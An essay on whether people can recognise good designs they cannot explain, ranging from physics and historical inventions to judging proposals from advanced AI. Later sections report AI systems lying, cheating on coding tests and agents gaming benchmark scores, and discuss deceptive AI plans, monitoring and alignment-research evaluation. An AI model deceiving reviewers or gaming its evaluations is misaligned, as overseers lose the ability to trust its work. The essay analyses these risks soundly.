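An unknown particle might still affect us at low energies, as electrons do. Carroll's answer relies on crossing symmetry, a property of these theories. If a new particle can push on an electron, then smashing electrons into their antiparticles should sometimes produce it. At an accelerator near Geneva, physicists measured the number of kinds of light particle that interact at least as strongly as neutrinos, and got 2.984, with an uncertainty of 0.008. They already knew of three, the three kinds of neutrino. Neutrinos hardly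 affect us, since about 10²¹ of them pass through a person in a lifetime and roughly one interacts with an atom. A particle that mattered to the body would have to interact far more strongly than that, so physicists should have found it at the accelerator unless it were very heavy. Very heavy particles would be too rare to matter, because otherwise their combined mass would exceed what astronomers observe.

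Carroll also considers an unknown force. Experiments show that any such force with a range of more than a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity, and the gravity between two people is far too weak to notice. At shorter ranges the force could be stronger than gravity, but ordinary electrical forces would still be much stronger.

*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on a computational complexity blog, objects that leading thinkers in many periods, including the ancient Greeks and the physicists after Newton, could also have claimed to know the laws underlying everyday physics. Carroll had already addressed this objection in *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life* (2010). He wrote that a century earlier, anybody could have refuted the claim by pointing at the Sun or a table, because the physics of the time couldn't explain why the Sun shines or why a table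 is solid. A blogger replied in *We Know All the Laws Underlying Everyday Phenomena* (2010) that hardly anyone in 1880 could have seen that these puzzles required new physics.

The blogger has a point, though there was a clue by 1880. Kelvin had calculated that the Sun had probably not shone for even 100 million years, while some geologists thought it must have shone for several times as long. Many physicists thought the geologists were wrong. So an absence of obvious puzzles is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Carroll's claim is safer because it also rests on searches that would probably have found any missing pieces.

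Carroll's argument rests on assumptions, and he names several ways it could fail. A force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a brain produced it and a melon didn't. Quantum events might only look random, or the world might not be entirely physical. A reader of *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge*, a post on Carroll's blog, argued that biology could involve undiscovered physics, because scientists who knew chemistry but had never discovered quantum mechanics might study photosynthesis and blame everything they couldn't explain on its complexity. Carroll generally answers such objections by saying that complexity alone is no reason to expect new laws. He seems more likely to be right, but this isn't certain.

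### Known rules with unknown results

Even if Carroll is right, the householder could still fail to recognise the air conditioner, because the missing facts, such as how pressure affects boiling, are not fundamental laws in Carroll's sense. Oliver Evans described the refrigeration cycle in 1805 without knowing that atoms have electrons. Giving the medieval engineer the equation of the Core Theory would not help him learn which fluid boils at 5 °C.

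Carroll compares the known laws of physics to the rules of chess, which a person can know without being a grandmaster. In his 2021 paper he says that understanding atoms doesn't help much with psychology or economics. This is partly because the calculations are too large. To describe 300 particles exactly, each with two possible states, a computer may need 2³⁰⁰ numbers. That is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is around 10⁸⁰. A single protein has thousands of atoms, so biologists measure what it does, or predict it with methods based on earlier measurements.

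Drug development gives some idea of how much the laws leave open. A company that starts testing a drug on people knows the exact structure of the molecule and has usually seen it work in animals. Regulators eventually approve only about one in ten of these drugs. The experts have far more than a bare description of each drug, but they can't tell in advance which ones will be approved.

Software might seem a better case for Carroll's side, since people write its rules. In 2014 researchers in the United States found that a program could change parts of a computer's memory just by reading other parts very quickly, hundreds of thousands of times. The reading disturbed the electric charge in neighbouring rows of the chip. A year later Google researchers used this effect, called Rowhammer, to take control of a computer. If somebody had shown the program to an ordinary programmer in 2010, he would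 have seen a loop that read two numbers over and over and did nothing else. He could have followed every line of it and been confident that it was harmless. (A designer of memory chips might have been more suspicious, because chip makers had long known that neighbouring cells can disturb each other.)

Psychology has even fewer firm rules. In February 2015 a photograph of a dress spread online because some people saw it as white and gold and others as blue and black. Physicists had understood light well enough for decades, but the disagreement surprised vision scientists, who wrote papers to explain it.

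Carroll's argument therefore weakens the comparison with the past only for solutions that would need new fundamental physics. He suggests that the last discovery in fundamental physics to find a practical use was the pion, a particle discovered in 1947. If so, nearly every technology since then has come from arranging matter in new ways under laws physicists already knew, and knowing those laws did not make the technologies easy to foresee.

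### Lead into gold

Known laws are more useful for rejecting proposals. In listing arguments against strong uncontainability, Yudkowsky says that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. A lead atom has 82 protons and a gold atom has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around the nucleus, which involves energies of a few electronvolts, while knocking out a proton takes millions. Anyone who knows this can reject a chemical recipe for turning lead into gold without checking its steps.

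In the thirteenth century the French draughtsman Villard de Honnecourt drew a wheel with swinging mallets that was meant to turn for ever, and engineers kept inventing similar wheels for centuries. We can reject all of them because we know that energy is conserved, which a medieval reader did not know.

A limit on one method is weak evidence that a goal is impossible, unless the other methods have limits too. Chemistry cannot turn lead into gold, but nuclear reactions can. In 2025 physicists at CERN reported that near misses between lead nuclei in their accelerator had made about 86 billion gold nuclei, which together weighed 29 trillionths of a gram. Clarke's scientist of the 1890s wrongly refused to believe in the atomic bomb because he considered only chemical reactions.

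Yudkowsky also mentions a weaker limit that doesn't depend on knowing the physics. If an undiscovered law allowed faster-than-light travel, it would be even harder to explain why nobody from another star seems to have reached us. This is slight evidence against faster-than-light travel, but it doesn't help anyone judge a new drug.

### Better tests

Controlled trials and precise instruments are now routine, but the medieval engineer had neither. A modern engineer with a laboratory can usually soon find out facts that a description leaves out, rather than having to judge the design from its description alone. If she received a drawing of a cooling machine filled with an unknown liquid, she could measure the liquid's boiling point at two pressures in an afternoon and then calculate what the loop would do.

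This makes the argument from the past much weaker where each part of a solution can be tested separately. Magnus describes a related reply to the pessimists: methods and theories improve together, so present theories deserve more trust than past ones did. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach adds that at least 80% of all scientific work dates from after 1950, because science has grown so fast. By his estimate, scientists had done little of that work when most of the famous reversals happened.

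Instruments measure only what somebody thinks to measure, though. Computer scientists had excellent equipment in 2010, but few of them were looking for Rowhammer. Better instruments also cannot make a slow disease develop faster or show a drug's twenty-year effects before twenty years have passed.

On the other hand, a well-read person around the year 1000 could know much of what his contemporaries knew about machines, while no modern engineer can. She relies on other specialists for the facts she lacks, and usually somebody alive knows them. She would be in the medieval engineer's position only if nobody knew the missing fact, which could happen if a machine discovered it.

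### A visitor who can talk, and lie

The observer in the Arbital story gets no explanation, but an AI system could give one. It could ask the householder what he knows about boiling and start from there, or suggest the demonstration with the flask. If it had five cooling systems to offer, it could choose the one he found easiest to follow. These steps would make him less likely to turn down a good design.

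The story also assumes that the drawing is correct. People in the past received no messages from the future, so they never had to worry that one was deceptive. A system that can find the explanation most likely to teach the householder can also find the one most likely to fool him. If the drawing comes from such a system, his refusal to believe in strange machines will at worst leave him hot when the machine is an air conditioner, and it will protect him when the machine is a bad one.

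### The chimpanzee in the tree

The medieval engineer had the same sort of brain as a modern one but knew less. A baby from the year 1000 who grew up today could become a refrigeration engineer. A machine might also differ from us in ability, and then the comparison between eras would understate the gap. Lessons can close a gap in knowledge but might not close a gap in ability.

Some people therefore prefer to compare us with chimpanzees. Scott Alexander, an American blogger, described both sides of this argument in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025). A chimpanzee might feel safe from humans at the top of a tree because it couldn't predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. A superintelligence might have strategies equally far beyond our imagination. In Alexander's account, more sober people answer that the step from chimpanzee to human may have happened only once. We can't build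 starships, but we can tell stories about them, so perhaps a much cleverer mind would only build things we had already imagined.

Being able to imagine a result doesn't help people recognise a design that would achieve it. Medieval storytellers imagined flying carpets and could easily have imagined a palace that stayed cool all summer, but that would not have helped them pick out the drawing of a machine that could cool it. We are in the same position with starships, since almost anybody can picture one but nobody could say which of ten detailed designs would reach another star.

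The chimpanzee is also a poor stand-in for the householder. It can't read a blueprint, so nobody can tell it the exact strategy and ask whether it expects the strategy to work. It faces an opponent, whereas the householder wants help. A chimpanzee would eat fruit that a zookeeper had kept fresh in a freezer, without understanding anything about the freezer. The comparison is more relevant to whether some things can't be explained to humans, and people who think human understanding has no fixed limits, as David Deutsch does, would reject it.

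Alexander looked for evidence in GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a photograph was taken. He had heard that o3, then OpenAI's latest model, had named a Californian beach from a picture of little more than sand and sky. He gave it five pictures he had chosen, after removing any hidden data. It placed a featureless plain in the right region on the border of Texas and New Mexico, about 110 miles from the true spot. It correctly named a place near a village in Nepal from a picture of some rocks and the flag of an imaginary country. It could not place a college dormitory or a patch of lawn. Its fourth guess for a close-up of brown water was the Mekong, which was correct.

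Alexander wrote that he felt like a chimpanzee looking at a helicopter. He ended up slightly calmer because the model seemed to use clues that people can understand, such as plants, sky and rock. But he wondered whether any feat seems ordinary once it has happened.

Readers then tried it themselves, and Alexander reported their results in *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. The model located several of one reader's ten photographs exactly, but it mistook Illinois for Japan, an error of 10,500 kilometres. It did best at places that tourists photograph. On one benchmark, AI models were about level with professional players. Trevor Rainbolt, a champion player, has apparently identified countries from pictures of nothing but blue sky. Alexander wrote that if this skill is real, Rainbolt is as far beyond most people as a helicopter engineer is beyond a chimpanzee. *Intelligence Is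 Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* also uses Rainbolt to argue that other humans can already do things that look like magic to us.

If an ordinary human brain can reach that level through practice, then the comparison between eras explains the feat at least as well as the comparison with chimpanzees. The game also tests something easier than recognising a blueprint. Alexander knew where he had taken his photographs, so he could check each answer at once, however strange it seemed. When he asked o3 for its reasons, he found them too weak to explain its guess about the plain. Someone who didn't know the location would have had little besides o3's record on other pictures to judge that guess by.

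### Eleven inventions

The air conditioner is only one example, and Yudkowsky chose it because it makes his point. The following table gives rough judgements of whether an accurate description of each invention, without a demonstration or explanation, would have persuaded the well-read engineer of the year 1000 that it would work.

| Invention | First made | Would a description do? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
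| Double-entry bookkeeping | Italy, about 1300 | Yes | It needs only arithmetic |
| Wheelbarrow | Europe, about 1200 (China much earlier) | Yes | He knows levers and wheels |
| Movable type | China, 1040s | Yes | He has used seals and stamps |
| Spectacles | Italy, 1280s | Probably | He may know that curved glass magnifies |
| Hot-air balloon | France, 1783 | Unclear | He has seen smoke rise, but never seen it lift anything heavy |
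| Pendulum clock | Netherlands, 1656 | Unclear | He doesn't know that wide and narrow swings take almost the same time |
| Bicycle | Germany, 1817 | Unclear | He would expect it to fall over |
| Vaccination with cowpox | England, 1796 | No | Nothing he knows connects a cow's sores with smallpox |
| Photography | France, 1820s | No | He knows of no substance that light could turn into a picture |
| Electric telegraph | Europe and America, 1830s | No | He has never heard of a current in a wire |
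| Air conditioner | Cooling cycle patented in the 1830s | No | He doesn't know that pressure changes the boiling point |

Whether he would accept an invention depends more on which facts he knows than on how complex it is. He could accept double-entry bookkeeping more readily than vaccination, even though bookkeeping has many more rules and vaccination takes only a scratch and some matter from a sore. A bicycle has simple parts, such as wheels and a handlebar, but he would have to know that a rider can stay upright by steering into a fall. One extra fact could also change his mind. If he had learned from someone like Onesimus that a mild case of smallpox prevents a severe one, he might have thought cowpox worth trying.

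The list gives almost no idea of how common unrecognisable solutions are. Four of the eleven cases (36%) are clear failures of recognition, but even a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 65%. This sample isn't random, because it contains famous inventions that all worked. Whoever draws up such a list also knows why they worked and finds it hard to forget. A fair test would include designs that fail, such as Villard's wheel, which an engineer of the period might well have accepted.

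Yudkowsky's claim is also about the best solutions to problems, while the table starts from inventions. Double-entry bookkeeping gets a "yes" in the table, but the best modern way to keep a company's accounts uses a computer and would get a "no". Counting problems instead of inventions would probably favour Yudkowsky's claim.

### The guns at Tanegashima

People who encountered a more advanced technology in the past usually had more than a description of it. In 1543 (or 1542, according to some historians), a Chinese ship carrying Portuguese traders reached Tanegashima, an island in southern Japan. The traders had matchlocks, guns that fire when a smouldering cord touches the powder. The main Japanese account dates from 1606 and comes from the island's ruling family, so it may flatter them. It describes the traders hitting a small target as the island's young lord, Tokitaka, watched. He bought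 two guns, had a retainer learn to mix the powder, and told his smiths to make copies.

The smiths were expert at forging iron, so they soon produced something that looked right. But they couldn't close the back of the barrel, which has to hold in the explosion. The Portuguese used a plug with a screw thread, and the smiths didn't know how to make a matching thread inside the tube. The following year another foreign ship brought a smith who taught them. The island then made several dozen guns in about a year, and by 1575 a single Japanese army could bring at least a thousand to a battle.

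Tokitaka recognised what the gun could do as soon as he saw it fire, and his smiths had two working examples to take apart. They didn't know how to make one part, but a visitor could show them in person. The Japanese had also encountered explosives before, when Mongol invaders used them against Japan in the 1270s. A medieval householder shown a running air conditioner would probably also have wanted one quickly, but his smith would have spent years working on the seals.

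### A writing system made from a glimpse

Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith in the south-eastern United States, had seen that white settlers could send one another messages on paper, but he could not read English and had no instructions for making a writing system. In about 1809 he set out to create one for Cherokee. He first tried to invent a sign for every word, but gave up because there were too many. Then he noticed that the same syllables recurred, and by 1821 he had a sign for each of them, 86 in all.

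Sequoyah copied the shapes of some signs from English print without knowing what the letters stood for. A sign that looks like a D represents the vowel "a", and one that looks like a W represents "la". He had taken from the settlers only the knowledge that marks could represent speech and some ideas for their shapes. In 1940 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber called this kind of borrowing stimulus diffusion.

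Many of Sequoyah's neighbours thought he was wasting his time, or practising witchcraft. He convinced Cherokee leaders with a test. He and his young daughter, whom he had taught to read, stood out of each other's hearing, and each read aloud what the leaders had dictated to the other. The leaders could rule out an ordinary trick without knowing how the signs worked. Thousands of Cherokees learned to read within a few years, and in 1828 the Cherokee Nation started a newspaper.

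Sequoyah could get so far from a glimpse because the facts he needed were about his own language, and he could find them by listening to people talk. When the facts are hidden in a material, a working example may not be enough. Europeans owned Chinese porcelain from the fourteenth century. They could see that it was thin, hard and waterproof, and they tried many times to copy it. But they couldn't tell from a finished cup which clay the potter had used or how hot the kiln had been, and nobody in Europe made true porcelain until a workshop in Saxony did in about 1708.

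## What follows for judging proposals from advanced AI?

Somebody who receives a plan from an advanced AI system must decide whether to follow it before seeing what it does. Europeans who tried to copy porcelain had the opposite problem, because they had the finished cup but didn't know the recipe.

Yudkowsky thinks people can't safely make that decision when the stakes are highest. He gives his reasons in points 28 to 30 of *AGI Ruin*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do at least as well as people in almost any domain.)

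### Three claims about checking an AI's plans

In MIRI's edition, the three points come to this:

- Point 28: the AI is smarter than its users in the domain where they use it, so they can't foresee all the options it considers or work out everything its outputs would lead to.
- Point 29: an output takes effect through the real world, which is huge and which people only partly understand, so they can't tell by inspecting it whether the consequences will be good.
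- Point 30: no output is both checkable by people and powerful enough to make the world safe.

Yudkowsky uses "powerful enough" to mean powerful enough for a pivotal act, a single very large action, carried out with an AI, that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He doesn't recommend this, and uses it only to suggest how much power a pivotal act would need. He argues that because people can't do anything like this today, the AI's plan would have to use things about the world that it had worked out and people had not.

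Point 28 is mostly the weaker claim that people don't think of every option. Deep Blue's opponents could not foresee its moves, even though they knew every rule those moves depended on. Someone judging one plan doesn't need to have thought of the alternatives.

Point 29 is the closest to the example of the householder with his blueprint, because it relies on facts about the world that people don't know. But it also applies to human plans. No engineer can tell from a drawing everything that a new bridge will do to a town, so people usually build, watch and correct. Yudkowsky rules out this approach with a separate claim earlier in the essay, that a mistake with a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, so nobody could try again. Without that claim, point 29 shows only that people should test a plan before they rely on it.

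Point 30 also starts from missing facts. The AI knows at least one thing that people did not, which is that this sequence of actions leads to the result they want. The same is true of any discovery. Cole knew the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 before his audience did, and they could still check his answer. So a plan can be new to people and still be checkable. It is uncheckable only if the connection between the plan and its result depends on facts they don't have, which is what point 29 says.

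Yudkowsky then says that an AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than a human, and that nobody could be sure of seeing through an equally clever person who was trying to fool them. The risk of deception is a good reason for caution, but the person being fooled may know every relevant fact. Yudkowsky also sets a very high standard when he asks people to understand "all the effects" of a plan, since doctors don't understand all the effects of even aspirin.

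Elsewhere in the essay he imagines a textbook arriving from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that reliably work. He thinks people could probably use it to build a safe superintelligence in six months. One of his examples is a formula used inside neural networks, max(x, 0), which replaces every negative number with zero. For decades most researchers used a more complicated curve that worked much worse in networks with many layers. Anybody who had read the formula in a textbook could have tried both and compared them.

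The textbook explains its ideas, and its readers have reason to trust it. An AI might explain its ideas equally well, but Yudkowsky thinks people would have no reason to trust it. So his argument seems to depend more on the fear of deception than on missing background facts.

### Honest advice that turns out badly

An honest adviser can still do great harm if nobody knows the relevant facts. In 1930 the American chemist Thomas Midgley breathed in a new refrigerant in front of an audience and blew out a candle with it, to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Refrigerators and air conditioners used chemicals from the same family for decades. In 1974 two chemists warned that these chemicals drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. A second expert with a strong incentive to find fault with Midgley's refrigerant would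 probably have missed this too.

A similar worry applies to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI-written research could convince people that a dangerous system was safe, even if no AI was secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They are mainly concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is wrong in a consistent direction.

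If developers train a system on the approval of such judges, it will tend to stop making the mistakes the judges notice and keep making the rest. Some of the remaining mistakes may be easy to correct but unlike anything a human would do. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that gives a test a file name containing the word "scheming", which reveals to the model being tested what the test is meant to detect. They also expect some sound arguments to use concepts that people can't understand, which would put reviewers in the householder's position.

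People could also combine correct findings badly. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new system is safe, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that this theory is wrong, which would make the papers worthless as evidence. The chance that the system is dangerous is then about 5%, fifty times as high. Reviewers could check each paper carefully without noticing that all ten depend on the same theory.

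### Leike's case for evaluation

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who now leads a team at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In a 2022 post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, he argued that people only need to build a system good enough to help them find better alignment methods, rather than solve alignment once and for all. For this to work, people must be able to tell whether the system's research is good. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he claimed that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce.

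Readers of the 2022 post objected that a system trained to write proposals that look good to reviewers will also learn to write proposals that fool them. As an illustration, one reader guessed that perhaps 2²⁰⁰ texts of a certain length would look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. A promising-looking proposal chosen at random would then have less than one chance in 10³⁰ of working.

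Another reader replied that the same calculation would also rule out proposals written by people. It holds only if the writer picks at random among everything that sounds convincing, which no competent researcher does. The reader who made the guesses thought that fewer proposals would remain persuasive after longer study, perhaps 2¹⁵⁰ if an expert spent five years on each. On his figures, nearly all of those would still fail.

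Leike distinguished two claims. The stronger is that unaided people can tell good proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. He thought this was probably false. The weaker is that AI-assisted people are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them. He was fairly optimistic that such assistance would let people supervise research that is better than their own.

He also pointed out that rejecting a good proposal matters much less than accepting a bad one, because the AI can always write more. This is an important reply to the air conditioner example, because the householder loses little by rejecting designs he can't follow if the next design is good and he can follow it.

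But the share of bad proposals matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers accept one good proposal in 100 and one bad proposal in 1,000. If the AI writes 1,000 of each, they will accept ten good ones and one bad one. If it writes 1,000 good ones and 100,000 bad ones, they will accept ten good ones and 100 bad ones. Asking for more proposals helps only if a decent share of them are good or the reviewers almost never accept a bad one.

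In the same discussion, one participant thought that recognising a good cipher was plainly easier than inventing one. Another replied that nobody knows whether AES, the standard modern cipher, is secure. He guessed that designing it had taken about a tenth of the effort spent learning which attacks a cipher must resist. If he is right, most of the effort went into background facts that reviewers now already have, which would make a cipher easier for them to judge, just as the blueprint would be easy to judge for a householder who already knew physics.

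Leike remained hopeful in January 2026, when he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He acknowledged that several earlier models had cheated on coding tests or lied. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as saying that developers can improve their safeguards "incrementally with our models".

If each model is only slightly more capable than the last and its failures are survivable, developers can learn from those failures. This answers Yudkowsky's claim that they get only one try, because they can again judge proposals by their outcomes. But it works only if the earlier failures resemble the later, more dangerous ones, and Yudkowsky expects that many of the worst problems won't appear until a system is already dangerous.

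### Sorting research by how people can judge it

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described three kinds of research that differ in how easily people can evaluate them. In "number go up" research, people can judge the work by an exact score, such as how often a model repeats a user's mistaken opinion. In what he calls normal science, no single score is enough, but experiments, predictions and sometimes mathematics can show who is right. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think about a claim and argue over it.

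Carlsmith believes that people have judged normal science well but conceptual research poorly, and that disagreements about the latter can last for centuries. Since much alignment research consists of experiments, he is cautiously optimistic that AI systems can do much of it under human review. Those systems could then run experiments on how to judge the conceptual part, which includes deciding whether a large body of evidence shows that a system is safe.

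His optimism is about AI research at the level of the best human experts, and he thinks work far beyond that level would be much harder to assess. He suggests that a crowd of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, even if somebody broke it into small tasks and let them hear AI systems debate it. Human experts could be in the same position with superhuman physics.

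John Wentworth objected that normal science depends heavily on conceptual thinking. He had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, and some sources gave about one millisecond while others gave about ten. Repeating the experiments would only have produced the same two numbers. Wentworth suspects that the shorter figure is the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells, which researchers mistook for reabsorption. Someone would have to think of this possibility before an experiment could test it.

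Carlsmith answered that he sorts research by how people can judge a claim, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test it, so it doesn't count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. If an AI suggested Wentworth's explanation of the two numbers, biologists could probably test that too.

Wentworth replied that this helps only with the problems an AI brings up. He can usually check whether an analysis has left out something the AI names, but he can't check a claim that nothing is missing, and he already finds that chatbots overlook confusions in his own work. Carlsmith thought that everybody who wants to automate research faces this difficulty, so companies will have good reason to work on it.

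That is a fair answer to whether alignment is harder to automate than other sciences, but it is less reassuring about the consequences of a mistake. People may not get to correct a flaw they overlook in a safety argument, whereas a company that overlooks a flaw in a new chip will find out when the chip fails.

### One model, two kinds of test

Two studies from the summer of 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 research tasks near opposite ends of Carlsmith's range. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used tasks with a score. They took ten known faults of AI models, such as deceiving people and agreeing with users' mistakes, and had teams of five AI agents devise training methods to reduce them. Each method had about half an hour on one chip to train a small model. A separate program then tested the model on three to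 five benchmarks, or standard tests, and calculated for each one

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is the cube root of their product when there are three benchmarks. A method that closed half the gap on all three would score 50%. One that closed 90% of the gap on the first, 60% on the second and none on the third would score zero, so the agents had little reason to specialise in one benchmark.

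For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven faults for which 28 experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150.

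Before each test, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method and its reasons. People could therefore read what the agents had done, but nobody had to recognise a good method from its paper, because the scores showed which methods worked. The study is a large-scale outcome test, and it is only as good as its benchmarks. Chen and colleagues say the benchmarks are only a substitute for observing how a model behaves in use, and they did not test whether the improvements would last through a lot of further training.

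An AI monitor also checked for cheating and confirmed 39 cases in 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The figure excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model questions whose answers could not be judged by a score. They found two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data differ from the data it learned from. They gave an agent the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power. The original authors then reviewed what the agent wrote.

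They gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had run hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped those ideas after small, weak tests and then defended increasingly narrow conclusions. One agent tried a few ways of detecting the change in the data, failed, and concluded that no such method could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues saw much the same failures when they repeated that task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

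An AI reviewer also read the drafts. It accepted none, and many of its criticisms matched the human experts', which gives some support to Leike's hope that AI can help expose flaws. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. A different AI reviewer recommended accepting some of the early drafts.

The human reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they had about as much background knowledge as anyone could. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to an unfamiliar one. Because the agents' ideas were familiar, the study can't show whether experts would recognise a good idea that depended on facts new to them. Experts disagree even about ordinary papers. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees reached different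 decisions on roughly a quarter of them.

The model may have succeeded in one study and failed in the other partly because only the first gave it a score to aim at, but the questions from NeurIPS also needed more original thought. The rejections are only early evidence about AI researchers in general, because there were just two papers and the team says some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They are stronger evidence that knowledgeable people can still recognise poor AI research when they have time to read it.

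### Five proposals

Each of the four routes to recognition is more useful for some kinds of proposal than for others. The table gives a rough judgement of how useful each route is for five things an advanced AI might offer.

| Proposal | Trial | Explanation | Formal check | Relying on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Can refute the claim but not prove it | Works for specialists | Strong | Useful |
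| Drug candidate | Strong but slow | Often incomplete | Hardly any | Useful |
| Large program | Good for ordinary use | Works for small parts | Strong where a specification exists | Useful |
| Economic policy | Limited to small pilots | Disputed | Covers only the calculations | Weak where experts disagree |
| Alignment method | Good on weaker systems | Incomplete | Hardly any | Depends on the advisers |

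Trying examples is a poor way to judge a proof. In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya suggested that at least half of the whole numbers up to any limit above one have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This is true for every limit up to 906,150,256 and false for the next one. A formal check doesn't have this weakness, but as the Navier–Stokes episode showed, it can't establish whether the theorem is the one people wanted.

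People can test a drug, by contrast, without knowing why an AI proposed it. In 2020 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that an AI model had picked out a likely antibiotic, which they named halicin, from a library of existing compounds. Chemists had first studied it as a treatment for diabetes, and it looked little like other antibiotics. The researchers tested it on bacteria in a dish and later in infected mice. Tests in a dish are cheap enough to run on thousands of compounds, but trials in people are not, so somebody still has to judge in advance which candidates to try in people. Even a successful trial can miss a harm that is rare or takes decades to appear.

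People can combine different ways of checking a large program. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported that they had tested compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, by feeding them random code, and had found errors in every one. One was CompCert. Its developers had proved most of it correct, and the errors were in parts that the proof didn't cover. The random tests were good at finding mistakes that nobody had thought to look for, while the proof covered cases that no test would reach. Neither could show that the program did what its users needed if the specification had left something out.

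An economic policy is harder to try. In the late 1990s Mexico's government paid poor mothers in 320 villages to keep their children in school, and more children enrolled there than in 186 villages that joined the programme later. A trial like that can't show what happens to wages when a whole country's teenagers stay in school, and a central bank can't set a different interest rate for each village. Carlsmith also notes that economists often can't run controlled experiments and have to rely on existing data. A formal check could confirm that a policy follows from a model of the economy, but not that the model is accurate. People may also disagree about whether they want the policy's results, and facts about economics won't settle that disagreement.

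An alignment method can do well in every trial that people are willing to run. As Bowkis and colleagues observe, nobody can put a very capable system where it could do serious harm to see how it behaves. Researchers therefore use weaker systems or indirect measures, such as tests of honesty, and have to judge whether the results carry over. A formal check would need an exact definition of alignment, which nobody has. AI advisers could help, but people would first need some reason to trust them, and the advisers might share the faults of the system under review.

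### Accepting only what people understand

A careful laboratory could refuse to act on any AI proposal that its own staff didn't understand. This would block plans that depend on people taking a crucial step on trust. It would also help the staff adapt a solution later. The navy, for example, could have kept its cure for scurvy if its doctors had understood what in the lemons cured it.

"Understand" needs a strict meaning here, because people are often convinced by explanations they couldn't use. One test would be to change part of the design and ask the reviewers to predict the effect before anyone measures it. A rival who had studied the design could choose the changes. A reviewer who had merely found the explanation persuasive would probably do badly.

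The policy would not have stopped Midgley's refrigerants, since chemists understood how they cooled a room. People can understand why a plan works without knowing everything else it will do, so they would still need to look for side effects and start on a small scale.

A strict version of this policy would also have ruled out general anaesthetics. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, but scientists still disagree about exactly how these drugs make people unconscious, so patients would still be awake during major operations.

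How much the policy gives up depends on how good the alternatives are. If the householder's only alternative were the stream, he would get two degrees of cooling instead of ten until somebody taught him about pressure.

The policy also takes time. At one eight-hour day per method, reading all 1,601 methods in the study by Chen and colleagues would have taken a researcher more than six working years. At the $150 an hour that the study's human researchers were paid, it would have cost about $1.9 million. Reading only the winning method for each of the ten faults would take two weeks. But a method can win by exploiting a weakness in the benchmarks, so the winners would need closer reading than the rest.

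Competition makes these drawbacks harder to accept. A company that waits for its staff to understand each proposal will fall behind one that doesn't. If six leading companies each had an 80% chance of keeping to the policy for a year, and they decided independently, the chance that all six would keep to it would be only about 26%. Companies that kept to it would still be exposed to the mistakes of those that didn't.

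Yudkowsky calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. He says a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one doesn't stop another company from building something dangerous. He thinks that even an agreement among all the leading companies would only gain time unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere. Carlsmith also doubts that the world could manage a long pause, but he considers extra time very valuable because people could check more of the work.

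An agreement would be easier to keep if outsiders could see who was breaking it. They could check whether a company had reviewed a proposal, but not whether the reviewers had understood it. Records of the reviewers' predictions would help, since an inspector could compare those predictions with what happened.

Competition sometimes favours careful checking. A drug company that can't tell a good candidate from a bad one wastes money on trials. For reasons like this, Carlsmith expects businesses to spend heavily on better ways to evaluate AI work. But businesses have much less reason to look for harms that fall on other people or appear after the product has made its money.

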